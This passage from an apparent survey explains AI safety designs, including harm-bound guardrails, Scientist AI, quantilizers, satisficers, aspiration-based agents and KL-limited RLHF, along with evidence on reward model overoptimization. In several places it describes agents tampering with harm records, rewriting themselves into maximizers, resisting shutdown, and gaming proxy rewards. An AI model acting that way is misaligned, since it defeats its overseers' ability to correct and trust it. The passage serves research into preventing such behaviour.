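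The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. With α at 0.005, theory C stays and the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.05, C drops out, the highest remaining estimate is 0.5 percent, and the guardrail allows the action.

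They proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true risk, at any time and for any action. The data need not be independent samples from a fixed source, which is essential for an agent whose own choices affect what it sees. The true theory does need a nonzero prior probability. (For independent samples they have a simpler bound, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations.)

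In the experiment, an agent chose among 10 slot machines for up to 25 rounds. Its goal was high payouts, but a payout above a certain threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. This design imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The agent's theories corresponded to 1,024 equally likely settings, so a guarantee with 90 percent confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001.

At values of α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. At values near 1, it rejected few actions, the agent often died, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The bound was correct, but in this test it gave no clear advantage at any setting where the agent was still useful.

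Bengio and colleagues also considered an agent that tampers with the record of whether harm has occurred. The theories "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" make the same predictions until the record first fails, so a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This is a more formal version of the argument about the keyboard.

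*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the harm-bounds paper, makes the guardrail part of a larger proposal for a "Scientist AI", intended as a safer path than building superintelligent agents. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would estimate what is true without pursuing goals in the world. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build the system.

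By 2026 the design had two parts, according to an outside description in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026). The *Predictor* learns to approximate Bayesian probabilities, and no training signal depends on the consequences of its predictions. The *Scaffold* controls what leaves the system, using criteria that its designers wrote in advance and that others can audit.

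*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes the case for trusting the Predictor. The Predictor's training data record a sentence from the internet as "source S asserted X", which is true whether or not X is. A separate variable represents whether X is true, and the Predictor has to estimate it from all the evidence. The probability that Bayes' rule assigns to X depends only on the data and the prior, so a Predictor trained to approximate that probability should have no incentive to distort its answers.

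That argument requires the trained network to come close to the Bayesian answer on questions whose answers nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why this is difficult in general. Developers cannot observe what an opaque system believes, so they can reward true answers but not honest ones, and the system may be dishonest outside its training distribution. The training data again fit both the intended rule and an unintended one. Scientist AI tries to avoid this problem through the form of its data and its training target, but whether a real network will learn the intended rule is an empirical question.

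In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported a formal safety case from LawZero for a non-agentic AI that would monitor, judge and block other models. That November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### What the guarantees demand

Finding the worst case takes a lot of computation. In inverse reward design, the normalizing term Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every proxy that Alice could have written, so even the small grid world needed approximations. The pessimistic agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference but need a list of policies that covers the whole class, which is also hard to compute. For the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. They warn that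 the network will have errors of its own and that the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit them, so the guardrail could become another proxy that an optimizer exploits.

The method of Plaut and colleagues depends on measuring how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. If the detector mistakes a dog for a cat, the agent will classify the situation as familiar and will not ask for help.

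Requests for help also take a long time to become rare when situations vary along many dimensions. In the 2025 result, the number of requests over T rounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would involve about 32,000 requests with one dimension, 530,000 with 10 and 930,000 with 100. An agent in a complicated world would therefore ask for help nearly all the time. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples would considerably reduce the number of requests.

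The human here is a mentor who takes actions, whereas in most schemes for overseeing AI the human judges plans that the system has proposed. Cohen and Hutter consider mentoring safer, because a person might fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions as disastrous and yet never carry it out by accident. That partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about plans that a user approves by mistake.

However, the mentor has to be able to do the task at least occasionally. In Kosoy's result, the bound on the number of delegations grows roughly as (1/ε)^(3/4) when ε, the mentor's probability of taking the best action, is small. The bound is tens of thousands of times higher for a mentor who finds the best action one time in a million than for one who nearly always finds it. Nobody knows the right steps toward curing Parkinson's disease, so for a task like that ε could be zero.

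A mentor also has to be extremely reliable, because most of these guarantees compare the agent with the mentor rather than with an absolute standard. A person who causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million decisions without one, and an equally unreliable agent would satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application if no such mentor exists.

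## Quantilizers and other agents that do not maximize

A pessimistic agent scores each plan by its worst case, but it still searches for the best plan available. Mild optimization, the seventh problem in MIRI's agenda, is about limiting the search itself.

### Why "good enough" is hard to specify

Taylor and colleagues describe three systems that overdo their tasks. The first is told to make paperclips and makes as many as is physically possible. The second is told to make only 1,000, and it uses every resource it can get to be certain that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. The third is penalized for side effects, and it puts the same effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it.

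Capping the score does not help, because a maximizer will still use resources to make success more certain, as in the cauldron example. Designers could penalize the system for using resources, but then they would have to set a penalty for everything it might use up.

In 2016, many AI systems were mild because they were weak. Game designers also limit how many moves ahead chess programs search so that people can beat them. A capable general system could get around such a limit by renting more computing power or writing a program without the limit to do the work. Penalizing optimization directly would require a way to measure it, and nobody had a suitable one.

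### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon called accepting an option that meets a threshold, instead of looking for the best one, "satisficing". Bostrom suggested building AI agents that satisfice. This works if the agent considers easy strategies before extreme ones, but Bostrom acknowledged that it might consider an extreme one first. Suppose a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first strategy it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the threshold.

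Stuart Armstrong described a further problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). An agent that maximizes some utility U gets at least as much expected U as an agent that only satisfices it. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would meet its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. This may be the easier option for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

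One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which becoming a maximizer is a satisficer's only option. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold, so her expected winnings are ½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect ½·8 + ½·10 = 9, so Sally has to become one before the toss to reach her threshold. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would not need to rewrite herself, but she would still have to turn down the 9 as a maximizer would.

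Satisficing does not rank the acceptable options, so a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to prefer staying as it is over changing. This answers other readers' objection that such an agent has no reason to change. Its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule or on the order of its search. It could also build a separate maximizer as a helper, which might keep going after the satisficer had met its threshold.

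Repairs to the definition have problems too. An agent that needs an *expected* 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10. If the designers instead count at most 9 paperclips before averaging, this gamble becomes almost worthless, but the agent is now an ordinary maximizer with a capped score. Armstrong also considered requiring that the agent's expected utility never drop below the threshold again. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its estimate cannot fall if it receives no new information.

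### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, chooses partly at random. MIRI announced it in November 2015. It takes a utility function U, a base distribution γ over actions and a fraction q. The base distribution might be how likely a human is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the probability under γ, and draws one of these at random in proportion to γ.

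For a formal definition, let M be the lowest value such that the actions with an expected utility above M have a combined base probability of at most q. The quantilizer then takes action a with probability

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q if U(a) > M,
- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) < M,

and the actions that score exactly M share whatever probability remains. Definitions differ on how to break such ties. The one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remainder in proportion to γ. At q = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can take only actions the base distribution allows.

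MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Suppose the base distribution is what human traders do, with the following invented figures.

| Action | Profit | Human traders | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and profit from it | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Excellent trade | $5,000 | 0.7999% | 79.99% |
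| Good trade | $2,000 | 5.2% | 20% |
| Ordinary trade | $200 | 64% | 0% |
| Bad trade | −$500 | 30% | 0% |

The human traders make about $123 per trade on average and the quantilizer about $4,500. The quantilizer raises the probability of a crash from one in a million to one in 10,000, while a maximizer would cause one every time.

It can never raise the probability of any action by more than this factor of 100, because Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

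E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_γ[c].

This is the inequality from Taylor's work on burritos, with 1/q in place of 2^u. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to picking an apple from a large heap. If only one is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

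Whether a factor of 100 is acceptable depends on the size of the hidden cost. If a crash does $10 million of damage to other people, the human traders cause $10 of expected damage per trade and the quantilizer causes $1,000. The quantilizer still does much better than the humans, with a net benefit of about $3,500 per trade. If a crash does $50 million of damage, the quantilizer has a net cost of about $500 per trade, while the humans still have a net benefit of $73. The two do equally well when a crash does about $44 million of damage. To choose q, designers therefore have to estimate how bad the hidden costs could be, and they know less about this than about any other part of the problem.

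### In what sense the quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other agent can do better under the same limit on cost. Suppose the designers don't know which actions have hidden costs, so they require the expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ for *every* possible cost function. The agent then can't take any action with more than 1/q times its probability under γ. If it did, all of the cost might lie on that action, and the agent would exceed the limit.

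Each action can thus have a probability of at most γ(a)/q. To get the highest expected utility, the agent should give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. In this sense the resulting agent, a quantilizer, does maximize, but under a constraint that accounts for what its designers may have left out.

The theorem also explains why the agent has to choose at random. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey points out that an agent that maximizes U plus a bonus for doing what humans commonly do tends to settle on one fixed action. If a million actions are equally common among humans and the agent always takes the one it scores highest, that action becomes a million times as likely, as does any harm it causes. If actions vary continuously, there is no limit on the expected loss.

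All this assumes the worst possible cost function. Designers who know something about the actual cost function can do better than a quantilizer, for example by forbidding actions they know to be harmful.

### When the utility function also leaves out benefits

The guarantee covers hidden costs, but a utility function can omit good effects too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes this case. It treats the true value of an action as the sum of the stated reward U and a hidden reward I, and assumes that human behavior loses at most k on average through I. The rationale is that people may forget to mention something they care about but will usually respect it when they act. The best strategy depends on what form the hidden reward can take.

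| Hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Can be any loss, but never a gain | Quantilize | E_Q[U] − k/q |
| Can be any gain, but a loss of at most c | Maximize U or imitate, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_γ[U] − k |
| Can be any gain or loss | Imitate | E_γ[U] − k |

Even when there are no hidden gains, a quantilizer has a better guarantee than an imitator only if its gain in stated reward exceeds the possible increase in hidden loss. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss could grow from 1 to 10, so the stated reward has to rise by more than 9.

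Hidden gains are a problem because of what Taylor called butterfly effects. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, none of which appears in U. People who act normally do no net harm on average. But the tenth of actions that score best on U might all come from the harmful half, and a 0.1-quantilizer would then do 1,000 units of harm every time. Taylor's inequality still holds but doesn't rule this out, because the expected harm from ordinary behavior, ignoring the benefits, is already 500 units, which makes the bound 5,000.

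Carey thought that unlimited gains and losses were the right model for a fully general, autonomous system, and under that model only imitation has a guarantee. He was undecided about narrower tasks. He still called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety up to that point, and thought it had received little attention because researchers were unsure which problem it solved.

### Several decisions in a row

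Most tasks take more than one decision. Suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each of six steps with q = 0.1. Each action becomes at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, but a particular sequence of six can become 10^6 times as likely. If a human would take some disastrous sequence of actions once in a million attempts, the upper bound on the agent's probability of doing so is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

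The agent could instead quantilize once over complete plans for all six steps. That keeps the factor at 10 but leaves much less room for improvement. If the agent spread the same factor evenly over the steps, it could choose only from the top 68 percent of actions at each step, because 0.68 to the sixth power is about 0.1.

A small game shows the tradeoff. The agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each number separately, both fall between 0.875 and 1, for an average total of 1.875, but some pairs become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes over pairs, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average total drops to about 1.67, but no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

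Quantilizing each decision separately would be acceptable if the hidden harms of different decisions simply added up, because the total could then be at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Taylor devised a scenario in which they do not. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share, and its base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the result would be a catastrophe. Yet no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin flip, so a bound that added up the harms would allow for only twice the harm. Quantilizing each trade separately would not actually lead the AI to write this program, but the scenario shows that designers cannot safely assume that harms add up.

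Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control*, from 2018, assumes something in between. It applies to a world with finitely many states, where the agent knows how its actions lead from one state to another. Each state has a known reward R and may also have a hidden penalty. For a policy π, let Z_π(s) be the share of time it spends in state s, with later times counting for less. If σ is the reference policy, such as a human's, the quantilal policy maximizes

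E_π[R] − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where η measures how large the hidden penalties might be. In the worst case, all of the penalty lies in the state whose share of time has grown the most compared with the reference, so only the largest ratio matters. If a human driver spends 0.1 percent of the time on the shoulder of the road and the agent spends 1 percent there, the ratio is 10. As long as no other state has a higher ratio, the agent's average hidden penalty is at most 10 times the human's, whether the trip takes six steps or six thousand.

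Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find this policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy generally has to randomize, as a quantilizer does. But the method covers a harmful pattern of actions only if the states record that pattern. In the share-trading scenario, each state would have to include the file's contents, so there would be about 2^1,000,000 states. Kosoy planned to extend the method to worlds the agent does not know in advance and combine it with her earlier scheme for delegating decisions to an advisor.

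### Finding a base distribution that is both safe and useful

Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem with quantilizers was choosing the base distribution. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task.

The two requirements conflict on hard tasks. Suppose a random action from γ solves the task with probability p and causes a disaster with probability r. To solve the task nearly every time, the quantilizer needs q to be about p, and the bound on the probability of disaster becomes r/p. If p is one in 1,000 and r is one in a million, the bound is one in 1,000. For curing Parkinson's disease, p might be one in a billion. With the same r, the bound would then be 1,000, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. A base distribution is good enough only if it solves the task far more often than it causes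 a disaster. Human behavior probably meets this condition for stacking blocks, but not for tasks no human has managed to do.

A quantilizer that samples actions from a very accurate model of one person would have hardly any to choose from, because the model would predict that person's next action with near certainty. Much of the remaining variety might come from the model's errors. A model of many people would offer more variety, but some of those people would be careless or malicious.

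A quantilizer is easy to approximate when q is moderate. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* described doing so by sampling many outputs from a trusted language model, scoring them, and accepting only those above the desired percentile. (Taking the best of N samples is a similar but simpler method.) At q = 0.01, this takes about 100 samples for each acceptable one. At one in a billion, it would take about a billion, so the system would need to search directly for good actions, and it is unclear how to train a search to respect the limit set by q. The designers cannot include the hidden cost in the training objective because they do not know what it is. They might work around this by training a second network to find cost functions that the agent would do badly on, but this protects only against costs the second network can learn to represent.

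In a discussion of risk-averse AI, a commenter on a newsletter by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, called training quantilizers an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Whether a quantilizer would stay mild

Armstrong's argument against satisficers is weaker against quantilizers. MIRI's announcement explains that building a maximizer can be a very good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If humans would hardly ever hand a task to an unrestricted optimizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, however well that action scores.

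The protection depends on how safe the base distribution is. Suppose people would launch such an optimizer in one decision out of a million. A 0.01-quantilizer might then do so in up to one out of 10,000. It could easily reach that limit, because the optimizer would probably earn a high score and nothing in the quantilizer's utility function favors staying mild. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one launch is about 63 percent. If the base distribution describes what AI researchers do at work, training powerful optimizers might not be unusual.

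Taylor and colleagues connected mild optimization with averting instrumental incentives. If a system had no incentive to modify itself or move its computation elsewhere, designers could adjust its abilities until it was just good enough for the task, without worrying that it would then acquire more resources and start maximizing.

### Corrupted rewards and gamed specifications

Quantilization can also help when the agent misreads its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that observes an inflated reward in the shower. A maximizer could end up staying there permanently. The paper's quantilizing agent, which builds on Taylor's, explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

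Suppose there are 100 states with rewards from 0 to 1, and at most one of the observed rewards is wrong. The theorem sets δ at 1 − √(1/100) = 0.9. It also assumes that high rewards are reasonably common, so that at least 10 of the 100 states reach this threshold. At most one of them is a false reading, so with a probability of at least 0.9 the agent picks a state that is truly worth at least 0.9. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.81. A maximizer might pick the false reading and get nothing. In general, if m out of n states are corrupt, the average shortfall is at most

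1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

With 25 corrupt states out of 100, the agent is sure of only 0.25.

The base distribution is now a uniform choice among states rather than human behavior, which works only if genuine high rewards outnumber false ones. That is plausible for a household robot with one faulty sensor reading, but much less so for a task with very few real solutions and many ways to fake one. Everitt and colleagues regard quantilization as an option when better data are unavailable. If the robot can ask a human in the kitchen for the true reward of standing in the shower, it may not need to choose at random.

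Carey tested quantilizers in three environments where the stated reward differed from the real aim. He compared them with an imitator, which copied all the human demonstrations, and with a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the stated reward. The quantilizers copied only the demonstrations that scored highest on the stated reward.

- *Mountain Car.* A car in a valley should get to a finish line quickly, but the stated reward is how far right it is at each moment. The reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
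- *Hopper.* A simulated robot should hop forward without falling, but the stated reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. The reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over.
- *Video Pinball.* The stated reward is the game's score, but the designer does not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The reinforcement learner did exactly that.

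The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner on the real aim in all three environments. In Hopper, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also substantially outperformed the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which is true only of the reinforcement learners.

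The pattern also differs from what the theory suggests. Video Pinball was the one environment where Taylor's guarantee applied, because the bumper trick could only lower the true score. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee, probably because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so copying them meant copying better players. In practice, having a proxy that tracks the true score among the people being copied may matter more than meeting the theorem's conditions.

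Small samples are another likely reason for the gap between theory and results. The quantilizers had a limited number of demonstrations rather than the full base distribution, and they only approximated the behavior they were copying. Hopper had 3,835 demonstrations, so the top 1 percent was about 38. Video Pinball had 380 in total. Carey also notes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world, where the error is in the model's predictions rather than in the goal.

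### Aiming for a target

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a utility function but limits how far it follows the ranking. Jobst Heitzig, who proposed a project on "AI that satisfies without overdoing it" in 2023, and his colleagues set out to remove the ranking. They argue in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* that nobody can count on finding an objective function that would make a very capable system behave morally if it maximized that function. They therefore study agents that receive an *aspiration*, a target for what they should achieve, and try to meet it without exceeding it.

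In a simple case, the agent has a modest plan that produces 4 paperclips on average, an ambitious plan that produces 12, and a target of 9. Choosing the ambitious plan with probability 5/8, and the modest plan otherwise, gives an expected total of 9. There are usually many other ways to hit the same target, so the agent can choose a safer one, whereas a maximizer has to take whichever plan scores highest. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which cites Taylor's paper, extends the approach to goals with several criteria.

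Heitzig's group does not recommend satisficers or quantilizers. They think designers should use explicit safety criteria to select among acceptable plans instead of leaving the choice to chance. This addresses one of the main objections to satisficing, that the agent's choice among acceptable options is undefined. But safety then depends mostly on the criteria. An agent that only has to meet its target on average can take reckless gambles, such as a tiny chance of making an enormous number of paperclips, unless some criterion rules them out. A quantilizer limits even harms that nobody has thought of, provided the base distribution rarely causes them, whereas a list of safety criteria covers only the harms its designers included.

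A modest target can also bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent that needs only a few trillion paperclips may expect humans to shut it down before it finishes, and stopping them may be the surest way to reach its target. Quantilizers have the same problem if enough of the plans in the top fraction involve preventing interference.

### The price of mildness

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers limited optimization, citing Taylor's work. It accepts the intuition that an agent needs more optimization to discover how to game a reward than to do what its designers wanted. But it expects the approach to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, not just the harmful part.

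Some of the lost performance is unwanted anyway. In the trading example, the quantilizer gives up more than $995,000 per trade compared with the maximizer, nearly all of it because the quantilizer so rarely crashes the market. The loss is serious on tasks where the best plan is both good and very unusual. A quantilizer can't distinguish such a plan from a very unusual one that exploits a flaw in its goal, so it limits the probability of both by the same factor.

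## Limiting optimization in language model training

Language model developers were limiting optimization for practical reasons years before Google DeepMind judged the approach's drawbacks too great. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read. But its scores are only a proxy for people's preferences, and a language model trained against them for too long can start writing nonsense that scores well. The usual remedies keep the trained model close to the model it started from, so the starting model serves the same purpose as a quantilizer's base distribution.

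### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. The model writes n answers to the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling returns one of n samples, and the probability that an answer appears among them is at most n times its original probability. No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely as before, and the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm grows by at most a factor of n. This is the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q, and it holds however bad the reward model is.

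A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16, but it always picks from the top sixteenth of answers. About 36 percent of the time, none of best-of-16's samples comes from that top sixteenth.

Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a model by the KL divergence. For a new distribution π and a base model π₀, it is

KL = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, rank all answers by score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the base model, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is the formula. For n = 16 it gives about 1.84 nats, compared with log 16, or 2.77 nats, for the quantilizer.

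The formula assumes that no single answer has much of the probability. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and includes examples where the true divergence levels off.

As with quantilizers, the cap applies to one choice at a time. If developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-16 answers and run the whole procedure three times, some answers could become 4,096 times as likely.

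### KL penalties and early stopping

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so nothing automatically keeps it near its starting point. Developers add a penalty for moving away:

1. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the base.
2. The model in training answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. The program subtracts β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each score. This penalty is large for an answer that has become much likelier than it was under the base model.
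4. A learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model so that answers with a high net score become likelier.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2.

Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, so training maximizes the expected reward minus β·KL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result by setting the derivative of this objective to zero:

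π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where R(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that was impossible stays impossible, but the factor for every other answer grows exponentially with its reward. If β is 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others.

Early stopping limits optimization without a penalty. Developers save copies of the model during training, check them with a measure they trust more than the reward model, such as fresh human ratings, and keep the last copy saved before quality began to fall. They can also stop when the KL divergence reaches a set limit.

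Reinforcement learning researchers began using KL limits to keep a policy near the data, where their estimates of each action's value were reliable, rather than as an attempt at mild optimization. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, list examples of KL penalties toward a partly trusted model from 2017 onward. They call quantilization "a closely related approach" and cite Taylor, Carey, and Everitt and colleagues for it.

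### Measuring overoptimization

Finding the point where answers start to get worse would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

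One of their test questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Best-of-n chose these answers as n increased:

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a jet that stirs up sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

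With 100 samples, the program had already found an answer whose proxy score was far too high. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth decline appears only in averages. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it was an imperfect proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score:

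- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the penalty β above. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. It falls back to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the downward term mostly to extremal Goodhart effects, where answers fall outside the range in which the proxy was accurate. The downward term was smaller for larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

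Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the base model but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty made training settle closer to the base model, as early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend on their training settings.

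A developer can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through, so that each reward model is used for only a small part of the optimization. Under simple assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, where β is the same fitted constant as before.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on human comparisons. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper among earlier proposals for reducing overoptimization.

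### What a KL limit permits

Gao and colleagues measured average quality, but quantilizers were meant to limit rare disasters. KL divergence doesn't measure this risk well because it averages over answers, so it can barely change even when a rare answer becomes far more likely. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer with probability 10^−12 and training raises this a billionfold, to 0.001. That answer adds 0.001·log(10^9), or about 0.021 nats, to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probability of all the other answers brings the total down to about 0.02 nats.

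Best-of-16 produces more than 90 times as much divergence, but it can raise the harmful answer's probability to at most 16 in a trillion. Reinforcement learning with the same divergence of 1.84 nats could raise that probability to about 7.6 percent if all the divergence came from making that answer more likely.

Training would do this only if the reward for the answer were extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when that happens by treating the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If true quality is light-tailed, that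 policy's answers are on average hardly better than the base model's.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the original model earns a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10^−18. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 answers raises the average reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.003 nats. If the rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

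Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that applies to quantilizers, although they do not cite the work on quantilizers. They consider a system that picks at random among the base model's answers with a proxy reward above some threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to the base model's level. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds, but choosing a very small q then gives no gain in average quality.

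The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Using the best such string for 1 percent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their theory implies that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty should keep improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues saw a decline. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

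*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n comes close to the best KL-limited policy for long outputs in a simplified setting. The proof concerns typical outputs, and the paper only conjectures something similar for atypical ones. Atypical outputs are the ones that matter here, so the proof does not show that the difference between the methods can be ignored.

### When the base model only imitates people

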